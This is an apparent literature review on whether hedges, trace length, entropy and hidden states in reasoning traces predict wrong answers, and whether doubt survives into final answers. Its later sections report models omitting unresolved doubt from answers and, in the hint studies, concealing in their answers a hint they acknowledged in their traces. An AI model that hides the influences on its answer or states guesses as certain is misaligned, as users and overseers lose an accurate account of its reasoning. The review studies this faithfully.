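The researchers tested seven models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks), and collected 5,455 usable answers. The average AUROC was 0.751 for the ratio alone and 0.790 for the ratio combined with stated confidence.

Of the 1,384 traces with no hedges (25.4% of the total), 96.1% ended in the right answer.

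Pandey and colleagues report that one way of filtering answers with their method reaches 89.7% accuracy, 9.2 points higher than with no filter. Overall accuracy must therefore have been about 80.5%, which means that about 75% of the traces with hedges were right. In this data, the absence of hedges was much more informative than their presence. Finding none cut the chance of an error from about 20% to 4%, but finding at least one raised it only to about 25%.

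Among traces with hedges, the ratio's AUROC fell to 0.70. It still helped, but part of its overall success came from separating traces that had hedges from those that had none. The main comparison doesn't include a plain count of hedges, so it doesn't show how much the checks add.

### How far to trust the 96%

The share of traces without hedges varied enormously between models. It was 4.3% for Qwen3-4B and 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which alone supplied 425 of the 1,384. Six of the seven models were right in at least 90% of these cases. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced only seven such traces, four of them with right answers. (Gemini, Claude and Grok supplied only summaries of their traces, which is a separate problem.)

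The uncorrected 96.1% is the figure to use, although Pandey and colleagues also offer a higher one, 99.4%. For the higher figure, one person rechecked the 54 hedge-free traces whose answers the benchmarks had marked wrong, and decided that 30 had been marked wrong because of bad grading or wrong answer keys, 16 were ambiguous and only 8 were real mistakes. Some of these corrections are clearly right. In one case, the model answered "period" and the key had "row number on periodic table", which is the same thing. But nobody rechecked the 1,330 answers marked right, and a faulty key can also make a wrong answer look right. Nobody rechecked the answers that followed hedged traces either, so there is no corrected figure to compare with 99.4%.

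The questions were nearly all multiple-choice, although some of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks ask for a number or a sorted list. Multiple-choice questions may well reduce hedging, because the model can stop as soon as one option fits, and they also let some guesses succeed. Pandey and colleagues didn't test open-ended answers or code. They also acknowledge that the method depends on style, so a model that learned to avoid hedging words would always pass the test, even if its answers were bad.

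In the first version of their abstract, Pandey and colleagues called SELFDOUBT a "production-ready foundation". In the version listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they call it a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic", which fits the evidence better.

### Does a larger study contradict this?

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues published results that seem to show the opposite. They collected 15,282 traces and responses from 15 fairly small models, some trained for reasoning and some not, on six benchmarks, three of which included images. GPT-4o then judged whether each text showed behaviours such as planning, self-correction or "uncertainty acknowledgment", which means expressing doubt, ambiguity or confusion.

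The reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often as the others. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 43.5% of their traces contained doubt, compared with 8.1% of the other models' responses. Much of this difference may come from imitation, since in the OLMo-3 family the figures were already 33.1% for the reasoning models and 1.0% for the others after fine-tuning on examples, before any reinforcement learning.

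The researchers then compared accuracy with and without each behaviour, and called the difference its "lift". On the text-only benchmarks, models were right 51.4% of the time when they expressed doubt and 65.3% when they didn't, a lift of −13.9 points. On the benchmarks with images, the lift was −16.1 points. Nyandwi and colleagues describe doubt as "weakly or negatively associated with correctness" and conclude that the behaviours training makes more frequent aren't the ones most closely tied to success.

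Nyandwi and colleagues wanted to know which behaviours developers should encourage, while Pandey and colleagues wanted to know which answers to distrust, but both found that doubt goes with errors. This negative link with correctness means that words of doubt can serve as a warning, just as doctors measure fever because it is linked to poor health.

They differ more on how strong the link is, though less than it first appears. Among Nyandwi and colleagues' text-only reasoning models, doubt appeared in 49.7% of wrong traces and 34.9% of right ones. If all we know is whether a trace contains doubt, the AUROC is half the difference between these two shares, plus 0.5:

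0.5 + (0.497 − 0.349) / 2 ≈ 0.57

The same calculation for the SELFDOUBT data gives roughly 0.63. Part of the gap between that and 0.751 probably comes from counting the hedges and checks instead of just noting whether there are any. Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 for hedging in final answers, so the mere presence of doubt is a weak sign of a wrong answer in both the trace and the final answer.

The larger study's results call for caution because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it judged each trace. This matters most for "confidence calibration", which the researchers recommend as one of the best signs of success. On the text-only benchmarks, 99.6% of answers were right when the judge found confidence calibration and 20.0% when it didn't. The judge was supposed to assess whether the model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, but such a large gap suggests that it was largely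 grading the answer. The label for doubt should be less affected, because a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is either in the trace or not. Other judge models also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o on this label (kappa of 0.71 to 0.79).

### Hard questions or bad attempts?

A smaller experiment in the same paper poses a stronger challenge. Suppose a model never hedges on easy questions and gets them all right. On hard questions, it hedges in half of its attempts and is right half the time, whether or not it hedges. Hedging would then predict errors across the whole set, but it wouldn't help us pick a correct answer from several attempts at the same hard question.

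Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. For every problem with both hesitant and unhesitant attempts, they compared the accuracy of the two groups. In the reasoning version of the model, hesitant attempts were right 0.6 percentage points more often, which is effectively no difference. In the ordinary chat version, they were right 9.4 points less often.

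So for this reasoning model, doubt seems to show that a question is hard, not that a particular attempt has gone wrong. That can still help a user who doesn't know which questions are hard. But the model was right about 88% of the time, so it must have solved many problems on all eight attempts, and for those problems the difference had to be zero whatever the model wrote. The test could still detect some differences, since attempts with a self-correction were right 26.7 points more often than attempts at the same problem without one. But a harder set of questions would have been a better test of doubt.

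Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did find that wrong traces on a set of visual puzzles called H-ARC had 0.43 more hesitation markers per 1,000 characters than right traces for the same puzzle, after adjusting for length and model. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so this compares different models, not repeated attempts by one model. On another task, which tested reasoning about relations, wrong traces stood out for repeating themselves. It remains unclear how much words of doubt help predict a wrong answer once we know how hard the question is, and this may well depend on the task.

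Nyandwi and colleagues also told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. The share of MATH-500 traces with doubt rose from 55% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell more, from 58.4% to 46.3%. The instruction changed other things about the traces too, so the doubt itself may not have caused the drops. But when nearly every trace contains doubt, its presence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

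### Doubt in explanations of a label

Hedging can also accompany errors outside reasoning traces. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers said in mathematics lessons as teaching moves such as "restating" and "pressing for reasoning". The models gave a short explanation with each label. The researchers compared 30,300 labels with those of human experts, and report that faulty explanations were five times as likely to rely on hedges like "might" and "could".

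They also trained a classifier to tell right labels from wrong ones using only the words of the explanation. Its accuracy was 81% and its F1 score was 0.83. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Judging by the published figures, right and wrong labels were almost equally common, so always picking the more common kind would have been correct only a little over half the time.

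This is less relevant to reasoning traces than the title suggests because, as Ahtisham and colleagues point out, the explanations are short justifications that come with a label, not the working that led to it. Much of the classifier's success also has nothing to do with doubt. For the label "restating", which requires the teacher to repeat a student's words, "verbatim" in the explanation suggested that the label was right and "rephrase" that it was wrong, because rephrasing doesn't count as restating.

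Even the researchers' example of a hedge is questionable. Explaining one wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume", because the object was floating. The researchers treat "might not be" as a sign that the model was unsure, but the phrase describes the physics the class was discussing. The model did not hedge its claim about what the teacher was doing. Counting hedging words therefore mixes uncertainty about the subject matter with uncertainty about the answer.

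### What one hesitant trace is worth

If a model got 20% of its answers wrong and expressed doubt before right and wrong answers at the same rates as Nyandwi and colleagues' text-only reasoning models, 200 of its 1,000 answers would be wrong, and about 99 of those would follow a hesitant trace. About 279 of the 800 right answers would also follow one. Of the 378 hesitant traces, 26% would end in a wrong answer.

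Doubt in a single trace raises the chance of an error from 20% to 26%. That is little reason to reject the answer, which is still right almost three times out of four. Doubt is more useful to someone who has all 1,000 answers and time to check 378 of them. Checking the hesitant ones would catch about 99 errors, compared with about 76 for a random selection. Across thousands of answers, even a weak signal is useful, provided that the model and the type of question stay roughly the same. Comparing two models this way is much riskier, because one may simply express doubt more often.

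A person with only one trace can read what the doubt is about and what happened to it, which a word count can't show. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) points out that a sentence such as "This result violates the constraint" can mark a change of course without any of the usual words. Those words can also appear without a change of course, as when "alternatively" introduces a second method that gives the same result.

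Where doubt appears in the trace may matter too. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked signals of uncertainty in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B as it worked through science and mathematics questions. The signals started at similar levels in right and wrong traces, but near the end they dropped sharply in the right traces and stayed high in the wrong ones. These averages of internal signals don't prove that words of doubt follow the same pattern, but they suggest that "I'm still not sure" in the last lines of a trace is a better reason to check the answer than several "maybes" near the beginning.

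## Do words of doubt tell more than length or token probabilities?

Hard questions tend to produce longer traces as well as more doubt markers and more errors, so difficulty alone can link doubt with error. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and writes "maybe" in 20 of the easy traces and 80 of the hard ones:

| Questions | Wrong answers with "maybe" | Wrong answers without "maybe" |
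|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Across all 200 questions, the error rate is more than twice as high when the trace contains "maybe". But among the easy questions alone, or the hard ones alone, the error rate is the same with or without the word.

A count of doubt markers partly measures the trace's length. Measuring length requires no word list, so counting markers is only useful if it predicts errors better than length does.

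### Trace length as a confidence signal

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested length on its own, treating a short trace as a sign of confidence. They used six reasoning models from the Qwen2.5 family and ten datasets, most of them trivia, medical or general knowledge questions. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence, using three prompts.

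When the prompt asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, length had an average AUROC of 0.60 for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model and 0.69 to 0.74 for the four reasoning models of that size. Stated confidence scored 0.72 to 0.76 for the reasoning models. Putting both signals on the same scale and adding them gave 0.75 to 0.77, so they don't entirely overlap. Length worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

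One possible explanation is the training method. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides the training signal for each attempt by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which could teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out this division. Length's AUROC rose from 0.56 to about 0.59 with both methods, so the division isn't needed for the effect, although the rise is small compared with the gap between the larger models.

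### Does length only measure difficulty?

To control for difficulty, Devic and colleagues ran one model on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated. Length did better than chance within every difficulty level. This control is fairly loose because problems at the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty, and those GPT-4o rates as hard may not be hard for another model.

Comparing attempts at the same problem is a much stricter test, because the problem's difficulty can't explain any difference in length. For *ShorterBetter* (2025), researchers had two small distilled DeepSeek models attempt 150 mathematics problems ten times each, and kept the problems with both right and wrong attempts. Wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this gap may come from attempts that got stuck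 in a loop, in which case length would be a good warning of a wrong answer partly because it reveals loops.

The pattern doesn't hold for every task. Wang compared right and wrong attempts at the same question by different models. On a test of intuitive reasoning, wrong traces were about 39% longer. On the relational reasoning task, the result depended on the analysis. Right traces were longer when the estimate of each question's typical length came from the models alone, and wrong traces were longer when it came from humans and models together. (On the H-ARC visual puzzles, people showed the opposite pattern from the models: those who solved a puzzle had spent longer on it than those who failed.)

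*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models performed slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest. The correlations between length and performance were all weak, and they were statistically significant for only two models. Thoroughness may help more in a task that involves searching a whole text than in a mathematics problem.

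### High-entropy words

Devic and colleagues think that length works largely because of particular words. Their argument uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06.

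Some tokens tend to appear at points of high entropy, where the trace could easily have continued differently. The researchers call these "forking tokens". For the reasoning model Skywork-OR1, the top 50 include "perhaps", "wait" and "maybe", but also "People" and "extremely".

For each dataset, the researchers counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared in each trace. In the reasoning models, the typical correlation between this count and trace length was above 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROC was 0.728 for length, 0.738 for the count and 0.739 for both together, so the two carry mostly the same information. Counting one word per dataset, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, but the researchers used the correct answers to pick that word.

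They also counted a fixed set of six words: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". This count's average AUROC was within two points of length's for all four large reasoning models. The result is weaker evidence for words of doubt than it seems, because "or" often expresses no doubt, and the search pattern printed in the paper also matches the last two letters of "for" and "factor". A count that includes every "for" will closely follow length, however much doubt the trace expresses.

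These results don't show that forking tokens are why trace length is a useful signal. Longer traces contain more of almost every common word, so the correlation would exist even if the words added no information beyond length.

### Length also works without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. A result in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) limits this claim. He ran eight models on five benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. The eight models include two Qwen3 models counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

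On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. The highest score, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. The two Gemma models are the best test here because the Qwen3 models had reasoning training even when run with reasoning off. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link with length, and reports that he was wrong.

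He attributes the disagreement to the format of the answers. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study included TriviaQA, whose questions have short free-form answers. On TriviaQA, length scored 0.61 for the chat model and between 0.73 and 0.84 for the reasoning models. The relevant difference is probably whether a question needs written working, since a chat model has to write more for a harder mathematics problem but can answer any trivia question in one line.

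Multiple choice also limits how well any signal can do, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. If a model's accuracy is a and blind guessing would score c, Althoubi estimates the share of questions it really knows as

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its usable answers right on GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions, so K = (0.386 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.18. More than half of its right answers would then be guesses, and even an ideal signal would reach an AUROC of only about 0.735.

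Althoubi found that length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500 in all eight models. Format probably explains much of this drop too, since length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on AMC, a mathematics competition among the four.

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the original claim. Reasoning training seems to make length informative on questions that a chat model would answer briefly, but in mathematics length can be just as informative without that training. Differences in difficulty probably also explain much of the scores on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems. A length that suggests a wrong answer on one benchmark may be normal on another.

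### What is left of the words without length?

Althoubi also tested hedging directly. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on MATH-500, a count of expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807. He then removed the part of the count that length could predict, to measure whether a trace had more hedges than usual for its length. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611. He concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length.

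That is probably right for most of the signal, but the correction can go too far. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the value from 0.467 to 0.148, which would mean that extra hedging strongly predicts a right answer. But this may be an artifact of responses with no hedges. If there are many, the longest count as having the fewest hedges for their length, so they look the most confident, although long responses are more often wrong.

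Wang's comparison suggests that hesitation markers can tell us something beyond what length does, because wrong H-ARC traces had more of them than right traces of similar length. On the relational task, wrong traces were noticeably more repetitive but did not noticeably differ in hedging. However, each model made only five to eight errors on that task, too few to rule out a difference in hedging.

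### The shape of uncertainty along a trace

Token probabilities can measure uncertainty without anyone having to choose which words count as doubt. The simplest score is the average entropy of a trace, but an average doesn't show whether the uncertainty came early or late. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracked where in the trace the uncertainty occurred.

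They measured uncertainty at each token in three ways: entropy, p(1 − p) for a token with probability p, and an estimate of how much that probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. They did this for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. They reduced each curve to five numbers: its averages over the early, middle and late parts, the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and r², which shows how closely the curve follows that line.

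For example, a curve that goes 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 has the same average as one that goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5. But the steady curve has a slope of −0.2 and an r² of 1, while the jumpy one has a slope of −0.08 and an r² of 0.16.

The resulting 30 numbers make up the "uncertainty trace profile". The researchers trained a classifier on the profiles of right and wrong traces. Its best AUROC was 0.807, for a Qwen-2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the two models trained specifically for reasoning, the classifier scored 0.786 and 0.727 on GSM8K, and 0.672 and 0.657 on a set of logic problems. A simple average of how concentrated the token probabilities were did just as well for one of these models, Qwen3, on GSM8K (0.728).

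Wrong traces were generally more uncertain throughout, and in most cases their uncertainty fell less steeply. This matches the paper's abstract, but its discussion has the slopes the other way round. Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in right traces for Llama-3.1, but in wrong traces for the reasoning models. Uncertainty in the first 300 tokens alone distinguished right from wrong traces with an AUROC of up to 0.801. However, all five models were small, and the main comparison doesn't include trace length, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty profile adds to length.

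### Lengthening a trace without adding information

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for uncertainty in a model's hidden states without training on right and wrong answers. They took words for uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" and "dubious", and for certainty, such as "conclusive", from published lists. For each word, they computed the direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to write it. They then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction to get an axis. They built four such axes, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

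They measure how strongly the hidden state at the end of the trace points towards uncertainty on these axes. They then multiply this by the trace's average entropy to get the full score, called U-Lens.

To control for length, they sorted the outputs into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows the AUROC before and after this adjustment, averaged over four benchmarks.

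| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different uncertainty words | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Length | 0.70 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.52 |
| Average entropy | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| Hidden state only | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| U-Lens | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.68 |

Entropy and hidden states clearly carry information that length doesn't. The result for words is less decisive, because the list consists largely of formal terms like "inconclusive", and about three-quarters of Gemma 4's traces contained none of them. A list with "maybe" and "wait" might have done better. Traces matched by length can also come from questions of different difficulty, so entropy may still be tracking difficulty within each group.

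Braun and colleagues then changed the length of a trace directly. Gemma 4 first answered 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, with an empty trace. The researchers filled the trace with "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and put the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that the model would still have given that answer.

Scores that add up uncertainty over all tokens rose, because every number contributed a little. Scores that average it moved towards the value for plain counting, which is very predictable. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 and 900 more have none, the overall average is 0.05. So padding can make the same answer look less certain by one score and more certain by another. The hidden-state measure changed modestly at first and then levelled off.

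This test clearly shows a flaw in sums and averages, but real traces are rarely padded with counting. It also covers only the hidden-state part of U-Lens. The full score includes average entropy, so padding would affect that score too.

### Which signal suits which kind of access?

If a user has only the text of a trace, length is the best signal to start with, as long as the traces compared come from one model and one type of question. Doubt markers give a similar ranking and seem to add little. Reading the doubts can still be worthwhile, since none of these tests measured whether the trace resolved them. If the user can also ask the model for a confidence rating, combining it with length works better than using either alone.

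If a user can run the question several times, agreement between the answers is a stronger signal. Agreement between eight attempts had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 in the eight models Althoubi tested, although the Qwen3 models were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer with reasoning switched on.

Among measures based on token probabilities, average entropy over the trace is a sensible choice that needs no labelled examples. The probability of the answer alone is riskier, because the trace may have nearly determined the answer before the model writes it. When Althoubi combined six signals, a higher answer probability counted against the answer being correct in all four reasoning models.

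U-Lens requires access to hidden states, which usually means an open model. Among traces of similar length, it outperforms average entropy by about two to six points. Another option is to train a classifier on several hundred graded answers. Braun and colleagues found that such classifiers reached average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on, but lost 10 to 22 points on others.

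## Does the final answer keep the doubt that the trace expressed?

Someone who sees only the final answer can't measure the trace's length, count its hedges or compute its entropy, so any warning has to appear in the answer itself. Several studies suggest that answers often leave out doubt expressed in the trace, but no published study seems to have measured how often that doubt was still unresolved when the model answered.

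### What a study would have to count

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Someone reads each trace together with its answer, and notes whether the trace ended in unresolved doubt and whether the answer contained a hedge:

| | Questions | Wrong answers | Hedged answers | Hedged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ends in doubt | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Trace ends without doubt | 60 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
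| All | 100 | 26 | 12 | 5 |

Of the 40 traces that ended in doubt (first row), only 10 (25%) led to a hedged answer.

Doubt at the end of a trace is a good warning sign. Half of the answers that follow it are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. A hedge in the answer is much less informative, since 5 of the 12 hedged answers are wrong (42%), compared with 21 of the 88 unhedged ones (24%). The AUROC is about 0.75 for doubt at the end of the trace and 0.55 for a hedge.

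Of the 26 errors, 21 reached the user without a hedge. In 15 of these, the trace ended in doubt but the answer left it out. In the other six, the trace ended with no open doubt, so even a model that reported every open doubt would not have warned the user.

Another 15 unhedged answers happen to be right, though their traces expressed doubt. The user can't tell that answers after such traces are right only half the time.

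Each trace has to be compared with its own answer, because overall averages don't show how often doubt carries over. In this example, 40% of traces end in doubt and 12% of answers contain a hedge. With those averages, the doubt could reach the user in anywhere from 0% to 30% of doubtful traces, depending on how many of the 12 hedges followed one.

Examining only the final answers is easier still, but it reveals even less about whether doubt was lost between the trace and the answer. In a study published in November 2026, Sadi and colleagues tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail removed. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so hedging only weakly distinguished the two (AUROC 0.56). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

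These figures are similar to the invented case, where 81% of the wrong answers have no hedge, but they could be the same even if the traces had contained no doubt. The researchers didn't analyse any traces. They ran three reasoning models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super) at the lowest reasoning setting, and two Gemma models with thinking switched off. The share of wrong answers without a hedge was between 71% and 83% for the reasoning models and between 61% and 81% for the Gemma models, so there was no clear difference between the groups.

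The researchers also told the models to answer concisely, which probably discouraged hedging, and their coding rules didn't count "likely" as a hedge. Their result is a good reason not to trust an answer just because it sounds sure, but it isn't evidence that models drop their doubts between the trace and the answer.

### The case for leaving doubt out

An unqualified answer is easiest to defend when the model has already resolved its doubt, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the robe problem. Mathematicians similarly leave their failed attempts out of a published proof. Pandey and colleagues treat resolving doubt as a normal part of a reasoning trace.

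Some evidence suggests that many words of doubt in a reasoning trace don't require a hedge in the final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the answer's probability jumped as before, across three models and three sets of questions.

This makes a simple word search misleading. Suppose another 40 traces in the invented case contained "wait" or "maybe" but then resolved the doubt. A word search would count 80 traces as doubtful, and at most 12 of them would have hedged answers. At least 85% of the doubt would seem to have disappeared, although half of the 80 traces had no open doubt left to report.

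But the defence only works if something in the trace settles the doubt. In the seating puzzle, a model might simply pick 240 and stop. The probability of 240 would then be high even though the model hadn't worked out which of its results was right.

To rule out the possibility that the model resolved its doubt before answering, researchers have to read each trace alongside its own answer and check that the doubt was still unresolved at the end of the trace and that the answer didn't mention it.

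### How much hedging disappears?

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of wording. The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Under three versions of the instructions, three reasoning models with visible traces gave a verdict on each of 1,200 texts and explained it in one paragraph. The researchers then counted words such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" per hundred words.

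All three models kept most of their hedging between the trace and the explanation. It fell by 34% for DeepSeek-R1, 31% for QwQ-32B and only 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. QwQ-32B's traces had 3.91 hedges per hundred words, so a 31% drop would leave about 2.7 per hundred words in its explanations.

These are averages, so they don't show whether the models had resolved the doubts behind the missing hedges. The study also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each trace tested its verdict in a way that could have changed the outcome, for example by making the best case for the other person. It found such tests in 50.0% of Claude's traces, 21.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 14.0% of QwQ-32B's. If hedges disappeared mainly because the models had resolved their doubts through testing, we might expect the model that tested its verdicts most often to lose the most hedges. Claude tested most often but lost the fewest.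 With only three models, this is suggestive evidence at best that hedges disappeared mainly for other reasons.

Some of the doubt also seems to have been justified. When the traces for a text contained a check under all three versions of the instructions, the verdicts agreed across versions only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when none of the traces contained one. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the paper gives two very different figures for how many traces contain a check, 45.8% and 85.6%. A reader who saw only a firm verdict on one of the less stable cases wouldn't know that moving the instructions to another part of the prompt might have changed it. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the doubts left out of the final answers would have alerted readers to errors.

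### Following one fact from the trace to the answer

Averages don't show what happens to each doubt. *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) uses a more precise method that tracks individual facts. Xu asked distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters to write short biographies. Biographies suit this method because each contains many separate claims, and a model may be sure of some and guess others.

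The method works like this:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences and discards those that only plan the answer, such as "I should start with her early life".
2. It labels each remaining sentence as high certainty, low certainty or speculation, going by the wording.
3. The procedure breaks both the trace and the biography into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia.
4. For every fact in the biography, a language model looks for sentences in the trace that support it.

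Suppose a trace contains "She was born in Leeds" and "maybe she studied in Hull". If the biography mentions both cities, the method matches each claim to its sentence in the trace and records the Leeds claim as certain and the Hull claim as speculative. Xu can then calculate what share of the trace's facts at each level of certainty appears in the biography.

She found that the models included high-certainty facts most often, but included low-certainty and speculative facts at only "a bit lower rate". The models therefore seem to have put many of their guesses into the biography, even when they had described them as guesses in the trace. The wording in the trace was related to whether a fact was true, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters.

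The number is unknown because the paper is a short, preliminary report that gives no figures for any of this. "A bit lower" could mean two points or fifteen.

The published measure also doesn't distinguish between biographies that keep the doubt about a speculative fact and those that drop it. It counts both "She may have studied in Hull" and "She studied in Hull" as including the fact, though only the second is a problem, because it presents the fact as certain. The paper also doesn't explain what happens when a model first guesses a fact in its trace and later confirms it, which is the situation the defence describes.

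The method could be extended to deal with both problems. It would need to use the last relevant sentence in the trace instead of any supporting sentence, and also label how certain the biography's wording is.

Xu also tried removing facts that had only speculative or low-certainty support. This could make the biographies more accurate, but it also removed some true facts. The doubt in these traces therefore contained some useful information that the biographies didn't fully reflect.

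### Do visible explanations smooth things over?

A model's explanation can also make a close decision look clear. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) tested what models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training. He asked about the same fact in two ways. In one version, he waited for the model to answer, then told it that a source gave a different answer. In the other, he told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Sometimes the same model accepted the document's claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

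One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer. The document described him as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, accepted this in one version and rejected it in the other. Both explanations mentioned that he was an astronomer, co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar, and both gave a confidence of 4 out of 5. The main difference was that one suggested there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. A user who saw only one explanation would have had little idea how easily the answer could change.

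For models with a separate trace, Jeripity Venkata compared how much the hidden trace and the visible explanation each changed when the decision changed. He used an embedding model to score how similar the texts were, with a maximum of 1 and an average of about 0.14 for unrelated questions. For opposite decisions, the average similarity was 0.787 between visible explanations and 0.709 between hidden traces. He concludes that the visible explanation obscures differences that the trace preserves.

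That may be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the evidence is thin. The three models had only 23 such pairs between them. Thirteen came from Gemini, which accounted for the effect, seven from Claude, which showed no gap, and three from DeepSeek-R1. Traces also tend to digress more than explanations, so two traces may be less similar than two explanations even when they lead to the same decision. The paper doesn't give the corresponding scores for traces with matching decisions, which we'd need to check this.

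Similarity doesn't measure doubt, because two equally confident traces can differ in the facts they mention. The main analysis also excludes responses that matched neither the document nor the correct answer. On obscure questions, these made up between 22% and 51% of a model's responses. Some gave an invented third answer, but others hedged or listed several candidates, which does pass doubt on to the reader.

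One possible reason for the smoothing is that models tend to change the certainty of a text when they restate it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), researchers had models repeatedly paraphrase and simplify texts, including chest X-ray reports. The meaning stayed broadly the same, but in some examples the wording committed more strongly to a single observation with each round. Certainty changed even when the new version was within one word of the original's length, so shortening can't be the whole explanation. A final answer isn't a paraphrase of the trace, but a model often has to restate its conclusion there, and could make it sound more certain in the same way.

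### A missing hint is not a missing doubt

The largest reported gap between traces and answers concerns hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. Others mentioned a leaked answer key or the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young looked at the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint, and searched for keywords such as "professor". On average, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. (Jeripity Venkata attributes these figures to "Yüksel et al.", but they are Young's.)

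A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared each trace with its own answer, as a study of doubt should. Of the 10,506 cases in which the model chose the hinted option, the hint appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. When the hint appeared in the trace, it was missing from the answer 63% of the time.

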